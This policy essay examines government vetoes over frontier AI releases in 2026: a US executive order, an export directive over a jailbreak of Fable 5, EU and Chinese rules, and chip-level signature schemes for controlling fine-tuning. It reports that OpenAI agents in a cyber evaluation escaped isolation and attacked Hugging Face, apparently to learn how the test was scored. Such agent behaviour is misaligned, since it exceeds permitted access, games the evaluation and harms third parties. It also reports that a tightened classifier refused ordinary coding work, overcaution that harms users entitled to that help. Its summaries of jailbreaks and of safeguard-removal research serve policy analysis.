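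Organisations that already had Mythos Preview kept it, but those waiting for access didn't get it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos Preview's capabilities and that Chinese developers were racing to catch up. If that's right, the objection did little to keep those capabilities from attackers, though it could still stop a bank or hospital from using Anthropic's model to find flaws in its own systems. Axios also reported that the White House was preparing guidance to let federal agencies adopt Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's blacklisting. The administration apparently wanted the technology for itself while worrying about who else had it, which is consistent if it trusted agencies to guard the model better than companies would.

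The dispute had no clear end. About a month later, the president signed an order that let developers and the government choose such users together.

### An order without a veto

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process for models with advanced cyber capabilities:

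1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, with the help of classified tests, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The developer can decline all of this. The 30-day period comes before trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait much longer. The order doesn't say what happens if officials dislike what they find, and on paper it gives them no power to refuse a release.

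Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This denial applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The government could therefore still block a model under export law, and it did so ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary process would leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

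The order also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, but it doesn't require developers to provide that access.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of vetted defenders.

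At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's foreign employees. Export law can work this way because letting a foreigner use controlled technology may count as an export even within the United States.

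The directive didn't bar Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a similar directive would be much less disruptive for Americans, but no less disruptive for everyone else.

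The stated danger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details, and officials at first offered only verbal evidence.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model tested could produce the exploit code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic has an interest in the results of these tests, and the Commerce Department hasn't published its own reasons. If the results are accurate, an attacker who wanted the abilities in Amazon's report could have got them immediately from another model.

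The vetted defenders probably lost more. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the directive also cut off access to Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards, for the organisations Anthropic had selected to use it. They presumably still had the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. The government may have separately worried about foreigners using Mythos 5, but it hasn't said so publicly.

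### What the new classifier did

On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic trained an improved classifier before Fable 5's return. The company says it worked with the government on this and that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, considered both versions extraordinarily strong.

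It is less certain whether the government made the classifier a condition. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That sounds like conditional approval, but he didn't name the condition in that sentence. Anthropic also had good reason to volunteer a change that would get its model back, even if it thought the change unnecessary.

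The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the veto changed the product partly by making it refuse legitimate work. It's hard to tell whether the change made users much safer. If Haiku 4.5 can do the same thing, blocking it in Fable 5 protects very little. But both sides may have learned something about more serious jailbreaks from the work, and the company promised to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

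Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce".

### A request that was hard to refuse

On 26 June, the day some American organisations got Mythos 5 back, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both announcements and a report that the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

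Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. Semafor wrote that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the model to "government-approved users", and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the partners as vetted by the federal government. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. That would be true whether officials approved each partner or merely received a list, so individual approval is plausible but unconfirmed.

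The government had no evident legal right to stop GPT-5.6, but a recent case had shown what it could do to a model it disliked. OpenAI could weigh 12 days of limited release against the risk of a sudden shutdown in front of all its customers. Under those conditions, a request can work almost as well as a legal right to block the release. OpenAI might also have agreed because it wanted good relations with an important customer, or because it shared the government's concern. OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become the long-term default.

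| | Mythos Preview, spring | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | GPT-5.6, 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | none made public | export controls | none; a government request |
| Stated danger | not officially published; probably misuse or theft | a jailbreak of Fable 5 | not specified in OpenAI's announcement; probably cyberattacks |
| Who went without | organisations waiting for access | all users, though the directive covered only foreigners | everyone outside a small group |
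| Default outcome | existing users kept it; rivals caught up | users fell back on older or rival models | users kept existing models |
| What ended the block | no clear end | approval, after Anthropic changed a classifier | government go-ahead on 8 July |

The default outcomes look mild because the blocks were short and other models were nearly as good. A longer block, or one on a model far ahead of its rivals, could do a lot more good or harm.

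### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary process in detail. They met the deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the process contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The order required only the benchmarks to be classified.

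Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several agencies share the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

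Excluding open models is a strange choice if the aim is to prevent harm. Review before release matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw published weights. The administration may have wanted to encourage American open models. It may also have doubted that it could do much about foreign ones.

In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese models. The framework depends on companies wanting the American government's goodwill, which Chinese developers don't need in the same way. If officials hold back an American model that has a downloadable Chinese equivalent, attackers can use the Chinese one.

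Secrecy can favour some developers over others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that most of the companies that have read the rules are big. A smaller developer can't plan a launch around a threshold it has never seen. A coalition from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework by 9 September. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a compromise where the tests stay classified but officials publish a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers can tell whether the review applies to them. That seems a good idea because it would hardly help attackers.

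### The government's case and its critics

The administration has explained little of its reasoning in public. Its best argument for the June directive is probably that it needed to act quickly. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the general public from using the capabilities of Mythos 5, and on 12 June officials had just heard of a way past some of them. They couldn't yet be sure how much the bypass allowed. The developer could switch the hosted model back on if the alarm proved false, whereas waiting risked harm that couldn't be undone, such as a break-in at a power company.

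Some invented numbers show how far this argument goes. Suppose a day without the model costs its users 1, and a day with a general jailbreak in attackers' hands costs 50. Blocking is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is general exceeds

$$\frac{1}{50} = 2\%$$

An official could reasonably have put the chance higher than that on the first evening. But the threshold applies again each day, and the official's estimate should have fallen as testers found that the technique was narrow and that older models could do the same. So the first day of the block is much easier to defend than the tenth. The company could also watch for misuse and work on a fix while the model stayed online, which reduces the expected harm from not blocking it.

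Officials can also argue that secret tests are harder to cheat. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses worry US officials. These are good reasons to hide the questions, but much weaker reasons to hide who conducts the review, how long it lasts or how to appeal.

Most of the criticism concerns the lack of a set procedure. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), published on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release, argued that the order had in effect created an involuntary approval system. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, called the result "a licensing system in disguise" and considered it worse in some ways than a formal licence, because a company has nothing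 definite to dispute.

The Fable 5 case is poor evidence for the Cato Institute's further conclusion that companies which don't submit to the supposedly voluntary tests can expect retaliation. By the company's account, the government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet the company still received the directive three days after launch. A developer might learn from this that it needs the government's clear approval before launch, or that cooperating offers little protection.

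Critics also worry about what a president could demand in return for approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions that have nothing to do with safety. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines officials letting one political party's committee use a new model before an election and shutting out the other's. There's no public evidence that either has happened, though outsiders would have trouble finding out under an unpublished process.

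Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both support a government veto established by statute. In its statement on the directive, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak, arguing that every developer's safeguards have such gaps and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

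Anthropic's position suits its interests, because a law that applied equally to its rivals would have harmed it much less than a directive aimed at it alone. The position is still sensible. A temporary power would let officials act on the first evening, and a court or a fixed expiry date would make them justify any order they wanted to keep in force on the tenth day.

### The framework at the end of 2026

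The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It doesn't appear to have become public by early December.

Some members of Congress want to replace the voluntary review with a mandatory one. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes its main terms:

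- developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version;
- the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model, and could get 30 more;
- the developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations;
- if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

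This would be conditional approval with a legal basis, and no response by the deadline would count as approval. An overworked NSA might also rush doubtful approvals just before the deadline, as drug reviewers seem to have done.

The bill will die unless Congress passes it before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, but it was unclear what AI legislation they would pursue, and some incoming committee leaders were already resisting a special panel on AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

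### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a veto over general-purpose models, set out in Article 93 of its AI Act. The European Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission has been able to enforce these requests since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

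The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a developer can work out in advance whether the strictest rules apply. The Commission can test the model itself and hold a structured dialogue with the developer before it demands anything. If the developer offers measures to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding, which gives it the power to require action as well as a veto.

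This procedure addresses several complaints about the June directive, but it may be too slow for the first evening of an emergency. The Commission doesn't seem to have publicly used Article 93 to withdraw a model yet, so nobody knows how long a withdrawal would take.

The Commission's power also applies only within the European market. If it withdrew a model that finds software flaws, European hospitals would lose access to the model while attackers elsewhere might keep it.

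### China's filing before release

China requires many public AI services to get approval before they launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering generative AI that could influence public opinion has to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators examine each service first, and it stays off the market if they don't respond. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

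The James Madison Institute says the Chinese government has a veto over which AI products its citizens can use and what those products may say. Much of the government's review concerns politics, so a model could pass by answering carefully about the Communist Party and still be very good at breaking into computers.

The technical requirements of 2024 include a limit on overcaution that would be useful elsewhere. A company has to show that its model refuses at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of acceptable ones. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's classifier, no comparable public standard limited how much harmless work it could refuse.

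China's rules do not cover companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without this approval. The rules also apply mainly to services inside the country and do little to stop foreigners from downloading a Chinese model.

### What a release veto missed at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a few days after GPT-5.6 was approved, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

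A veto over public release doesn't cover an evaluation, and none of the government powers described above would clearly have reached these agents:

- The American framework asks for models that are close to public release, and a developer may test a model's cyber abilities long before then.
- A directive like the one in June could have removed foreign employees from the project, but American staff could have run the same test.
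- The EU's AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI had intended this one to be closed. If the agents ran on a model already on sale, the Commission could have acted, but probably only after the attack.
- China's approval covers services for the public.

The American AI Security Act might not have helped either, because its review comes before release or deployment. That would depend largely on whether regulators counted an internal test as deployment.

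Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. To stop the attack, a regulator with the right to halt the test at any moment would also have needed to know about it before OpenAI did.

A government could ask for a veto over tests as well. Before running an evaluation like this one, developers would have to show that their agents couldn't escape. But developers and officials learn that a model is dangerous through such evaluations, so if regulators refused too many, they would know less when deciding on release. A veto limited to tests without adequate containment would be better, provided that someone could reliably judge the containment, since OpenAI evidently misjudged its own.

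The first government response to address this problem directly has been voluntary. In September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and they met again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by the end of the year the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce controls to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The company would still decide whether to run a test.

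## Can a veto over fine-tuning survive once someone else holds the weights?

With present methods, a veto over fine-tuning mostly can't survive once someone else holds the weights. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse a fine-tuning job or withdraw the fine-tuned model later. If a customer holds the weights, a refusal works only if the customer complies, and if the weights are public, it hardly works. Some researchers therefore propose putting the veto into AI chips, which are much harder to copy than weights, but their designs would control large training runs better than fine-tuning.

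### What an approval covers

A regulator that approves a model has tested one set of weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the regulator may know little about the version that people end up using.

Fine-tuning can make a model harmful even if nobody intends it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. A hospital that trained a model to write better discharge letters might find that it also answered dangerous questions it had previously refused.

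*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous capabilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. Tests of the safeguarded version therefore become a worse guide to what the model can do without safeguards. The paper recommends that developers of open-weight models test deliberately altered versions before release. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

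The law can treat a heavily altered model as a new one. Under EU rules, a company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its "provider". The second review in the proposed American AI Security Act has a similar purpose. Such rules extend a veto to fine-tuning, but a regulator can't apply them to changes it doesn't know about.

### When the developer keeps the weights

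A customer who wants a fine-tuned version of a hosted model sends the developer a set of training examples. The developer can check them and refuse the job. If it accepts, it trains the model on its own servers and can test the result before the customer uses it. The customer never gets the weights, so the developer can still close the account or delete the altered model months later.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences which adjust training while it is under way, or repair the model afterwards, need someone with central control over fine-tuning. Even so, *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) notes that customers can sometimes fine-tune a closed model to get past its safeguards.

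Recognising a harmful fine-tuning job is the hard part. Customers can disguise harmful training data, and Casper and colleagues list reliable detection as an open problem. Checking the training examples isn't enough, because even harmless ones can weaken safeguards, so the developer also has to test the fine-tuned model.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example of screening, that 10 of 10,000 jobs are harmful, and a filter catches nine of them but also flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It flags about 109 jobs, roughly 100 of them innocent. If the developer refuses them all, about 100 customers lose a legitimate service, so it would do better to have staff review the flagged jobs. One harmful job still gets through, but the developer can withdraw that model if it later notices misuse.

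A customer the developer turns away can fine-tune a public model instead, so screening prevents only the harm that the developer's model would have added beyond what a public model makes possible.

### When a customer or partner runs the model

If a customer runs the model on its own machines, perhaps because its data is too sensitive to leave the building, the developer can forbid fine-tuning only by contract, much as American nuclear agreements forbid altering plutonium without consent. Nothing in the weights prevents the customer from training them further, and the developer may have no way of noticing, just as Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude Gov.

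The developer can negotiate a right to inspect the customer's machines and training records. Casper and colleagues describe tools that might help an inspector, including statistical tests for whether one model descends from another and cryptographic records of a model's training. But an inspector can examine only the copies the customer shows, and the customer could keep another elsewhere. A developer that finds a breach can sue, end the contract or withhold its next model. These penalties are serious for a company that depends on the developer, but they don't delete a hidden copy.

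In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) considered an international AI laboratory that would send its weights to licensed organisations in each member country. The licensees could fine-tune the model for local needs. They called secure transfer an extremely challenging problem because every licensee would need very strong protection against theft. One careless licensee could be enough to make the model public.

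The developer might keep some technical control by handing over only part of the model. In a split deployment, some of the model runs on the customer's machines and the rest on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop the model by switching off its share. Constant communication between the two parts slows the model down, though, and Casper and colleagues say researchers don't yet know how easily a customer could reconstruct the missing part.

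A developer could also hand over encrypted weights that let the customer run the model only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing systems of this kind can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion.

### When the weights are public

An open-model licence is a set of terms that comes with the file. Srikumar and colleagues mention licences that restrict use by the size of a company's user base, or by users' age or location. A licence can also forbid harmful uses or particular kinds of fine-tuning. To enforce a licence, the developer has to find out who broke it, and then sue them or ask a hosting platform to remove their version.

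A responsible-use licence can work against a bank or a hospital, which can be identified and sued, but it does little against an anonymous criminal. It may therefore stop cautious organisations from doing something useful while reckless people ignore it. Srikumar and colleagues concluded that such licences may have limited practical effect because they are hard to enforce.

Tse and colleagues report that a model's original restrictions don't reliably carry over when people alter it and upload the new version. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also say that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break the platforms' rules.

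A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer roll the model back for everyone who uses it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI could have published a safer version, but each user would have had to choose to install it.

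A developer's last dependable veto over a public model is therefore the decision to publish its weights. The Chinese developer Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights. The framework by Tse and colleagues presents this as a good example, and although Z.AI's staff helped write the framework, the approach is sensible.

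### Can a released model resist retraining?

A developer that can't control what people do with a released model might at least make harmful retraining difficult. Researchers have made some progress on this, but people can still remove the safeguards.

The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. According to Casper and colleagues, this can greatly reduce what a model knows about topics relevant to biological weapons. One of them, Kyle O'Brien, led a project that filtered the data using less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining much better than models whose safeguards were added later, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

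Filtering has several limits:

- O'Brien's filter also discarded many harmless documents.
- A filter that researchers tried on gpt-oss was ineffective, so the details seem to matter a lot.
- The method seems to work for whole fields of science, but not for a general tendency such as refusing harmful requests.
- A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it if someone supplies a textbook or a scientific paper.

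It is also unclear whether filtering can separate attack from defence in computer security. A developer who removed everything that could help attackers from a flaw-finding model's training data might leave defenders with a model that couldn't find flaws.

Researchers have also tried to train models so that their safeguards are hard to remove. Those who develop these methods often report that the safeguards survived thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the safeguards survived several hundred steps at best when other researchers tested such methods.

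Hossain and colleagues ran a broad independent test on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They made every model highly compliant with harmful requests while lowering its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. The models were small by frontier standards, so the result may not carry over exactly to larger ones, but it is still strong evidence against relying on today's defences.

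Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this expensive. Fine-tuning the largest models is already expensive because it takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But as Tse and colleagues point out, once one skilled team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can download it. Making removal ten times as expensive would help only if it deterred every group with the skill and the motive, or if platforms took the altered copies down quickly.

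A newer idea is to train a model so that certain capabilities sit in separate modules, which the developer leaves out of the public release. A developer could then publish a general model and give its flaw-finding module only to vetted defenders. Researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### Moving the veto to the chips

Anyone can copy weights, but only a few companies can make the chips that frontier models need. Three proposals would therefore make these chips check for a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

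Sastry and colleagues suggested in 2024 that several parties could share control of a "start switch" for risky training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Onni Aarne and James Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that would sit beside each AI chip and enforce rules agreed by governments. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in *d/acc* (2025) that AI chips should need new signatures every week to keep running.

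| | Who signs | What a missing signature stops | What remains allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start switch | all the chosen parties, such as regulators, auditors or an international body | one large training run or other job | small-scale computing |
| Flexible guarantees | all approvers, probably major states or blocs, for new rules; fewer to extend old ones | new rules; if the old rules also expire, the chips themselves | whatever the current rules permit, and possibly a protected minimum |
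| Weekly signatures | three international bodies, at least one with no military ties | every chip in the scheme at once | consumer hardware |

With a start switch, the signers could refuse one dangerous training run and let the others go ahead. To do this well, they would need to know a good deal about each run, much of which developers would want to keep secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest that developers might use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the information behind it.

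Buterin's signers wouldn't need to know anything about individual computing jobs. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signers couldn't keep a friendly army's data centres running while shutting down everyone else's. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years if AI became dangerous enough, and would use this only if legal liability proved too weak. He argued that the scheme would burden developers little until the cut was made.

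The drawback is that the signers couldn't stop a dangerous training run without also stopping useful services, such as a hospital's AI, that ran on the same kind of chip.

None of these designs would do much about small fine-tuning jobs. Fine-tuning usually needs far less computing power than training a model from scratch, so it can fall below the scale that the rules cover. A chip also can't easily detect harmful jobs, since whether a job is harmful often depends on how people use the resulting model.

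Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a rule-breaker would need to tamper with a large number of chips to train a forbidden model, but only a few to fine-tune one. They suggest that inspectors test a random sample of new chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone has tampered with $n$ chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.999^n$$

The chance of detection is 63 per cent for 1,000 chips, but only 0.8 per cent for eight. Other checks might still detect the eight chips, but a veto over fine-tuning would depend heavily on those checks.

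The hardware could help more if it kept frontier models from leaving the system. Chips used for research could send a model only to devices verified to be running suitable rules. Anyone who wanted to fine-tune the model would then have to use a chip running those rules. But tampering with a single device might be enough to get the model out, and the scheme wouldn't restrict the use of weights already public.

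### Is one approver's power to halt everything a defect?

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each set of rules expires after a fixed period, such as three months, and the approvers have to sign a new set. If they can't agree and nobody can extend the old rules, every chip locks. Any one approver could therefore threaten to shut down the whole industry unless it got what it wanted.

Aarne and Petrie mostly treat this as a danger. In the worst case they describe, a state has secretly found a way to break the locks on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign, disabling its rivals' chips while its own kept working. Sastry and colleagues worried more generally that a start switch would give each holder enormous power, including the power to block useful progress.

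The argument for seeking the power to block as an end in itself, which Aarne and Petrie also consider, is that advanced AI could affect everyone, perhaps catastrophically, so nobody should develop it without the consent of all the major parties. A state with few AI companies of its own could also threaten to block in order to demand stricter safety rules or a share of the benefits.

The designers can adjust this power by choosing how many signatures are enough to extend the old rules. If there are $n$ approvers and $m$ of them can grant an extension, the number that must refuse before the chips lock is

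$$n - m + 1$$

If an extension needs signatures from all three approvers, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If it needs two signatures, two approvers have to refuse, and if it needs only one, all three do.

Making extensions easy creates a different problem. Suppose all three approvers sign stricter rules after a frightening discovery. If one signature can extend the old rules, one of the three could secretly sign an extension for its own data centres and carry on as before. Requiring two signatures makes this harder, but two approvers could then work together to threaten the third.

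Making the old rules easy to extend also changes what an approver's veto protects. New rules would still need every signature, so a single approver could block a new safety rule while the chips kept running under the old ones. Aarne and Petrie note that the approver most willing to take risks would then largely decide how strict the rules were. What happens when the old rules expire therefore determines whether a state can veto dangerous computing or veto safety rules.

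The case for the veto seems stronger for research than for everyday use. Halting the training of new frontier models for a few months would delay their benefits, but halting the chips behind existing services could cause immediate harm. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the veto might cover only research chips, while chips that run existing models would fall back to rules that only prevent their use for research.

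### A protected minimum of computation

Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline ruleset, which would keep small-scale computing available during a deadlock, to a bill of rights. To qualify, a chip would have to verify that it belonged to a small enough cluster with limited outside connections. The designers could also guarantee that certain jobs, such as running a model that had passed its safety tests, would always be allowed once authorities had approved them.

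This second guarantee would matter a lot to a hospital, because governments in a later dispute couldn't switch off a model it already used. It would also prevent the approvers from withdrawing their permission if researchers found a serious danger in an approved model.

Protecting small-scale computing also leaves room for harmful fine-tuning. Lowering the limit would catch more of it but would also restrict more students, small companies and private users. Aarne and Petrie suggest setting the limit at roughly the computing power that criminals could get anyway, for example from consumer chips. That seems reasonable, since a lower limit would mainly burden people who obey the rules.

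The harm someone could do within the limit would probably grow over time, as better methods let people do more with the same chips. Buterin called his own scheme a stopgap for a similar reason. He expected that something possible on a supercomputer today would probably be possible on a laptop five years later.

### What exists and what is only a design

Companies already sell chips with security modules and some resistance to tampering, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan have produced designs that others could build on. Aarne and Petrie warn that manufacturers designed the commercial versions to resist attackers much less determined than a hostile government. They also think states that distrust each other might insist on designing a new system together, or on using two security processors from rival blocs that would lock the chip if their outputs didn't match.

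The complete systems exist only as proposals. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that the feasibility of such mechanisms was unproven. Aarne and Petrie still described theirs as a proposed technology in April 2025, and expected the baseline ruleset to be too difficult for early versions. A related idea is to encrypt a model so that it runs only after an authorised party unlocks it. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated this at the scale of a frontier model.

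Even a finished design would apply only to new chips. Governments would have to register or replace the many existing AI chips that lack such locks, since their owners could otherwise keep using them to train and fine-tune models without anyone's signature.

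## What has to be added to a veto to secure a good outcome?

To secure a good outcome, a veto holder needs either a useful fallback that takes effect when it blocks something, or a right to make somebody supply what is missing. Weaker additions, such as deadlines, conditions and counter-proposals, can improve a plan, but the developer can still abandon it.

Suppose the best outcome is that vetted defenders get the flaw-finding model and attackers don't. An eager developer wants to release the model to everyone but would settle for serving defenders. A reluctant developer would rather shelve it than serve defenders alone.

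| Added to the veto | What it repairs | New power it creates | Would a reluctant developer's model reach defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, deadlines and appeal | delay and arbitrary refusals | judges can overrule the holder | no |
| Conditional approval | promises that the developer could break after launch | the holder can attach demands | no |
| Right to put forward an alternative | the developer's control over what is on offer | the holder can set the agenda | no |
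| Fallback agreed beforehand | a harmful default outcome | the holder can start the fallback by refusing | yes, if someone else can run the model |
| Duty to supply | the developer's refusal to act | the holder can give orders | probably, if the model already exists |

### Reasons, deadlines and appeal

If the veto holder has to give written reasons, the developer knows what to change. A deadline stops the holder from blocking a plan by ignoring it, and an appeal lets someone else correct the holder's mistakes.

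American states have a veto with limits like these under section 401 of the Clean Water Act. A company that needs a federal licence for a dam usually also needs the state to certify that the dam will meet water-quality standards. The company can challenge a refusal in court. If the state doesn't act within a reasonable time, at most a year, it loses its veto over that project.

California and Oregon got around the deadline with the help of PacifiCorp, a power company with dams on the Klamath River. For more than a decade, PacifiCorp withdrew and resubmitted its application every year, which reset the deadline. Meanwhile, its old dams kept running on temporary licences. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that the states had lost their veto.

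The tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had to bring that case because the states and the company had agreed to the delay. A right of appeal is therefore more useful if the people who lose from a delay can use it too. For the flaw-finding model, those people would include hospitals and software maintainers waiting for access.

Congress may tighten such deadlines. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a Senate permitting bill that would give agencies two years to finish a full environmental impact statement, with consequences if they were late. The bill would also narrow state water-quality reviews for some pipelines and power lines. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance the bill but had not yet held a final vote.

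A deadline for the regulator's decision could matter a lot to defenders. Mosk estimated that firms with early access to Mythos Preview each disclosed about 36 more flaws per month. At that rate, a regulator that took six months instead of one to approve access would delay the disclosure of about 180 flaws per firm. But the deadline never starts if a reluctant developer doesn't apply for approval.

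### Conditional approval

A veto holder that can also write conditions into a licence keeps some influence after the launch, because it can still enforce them.

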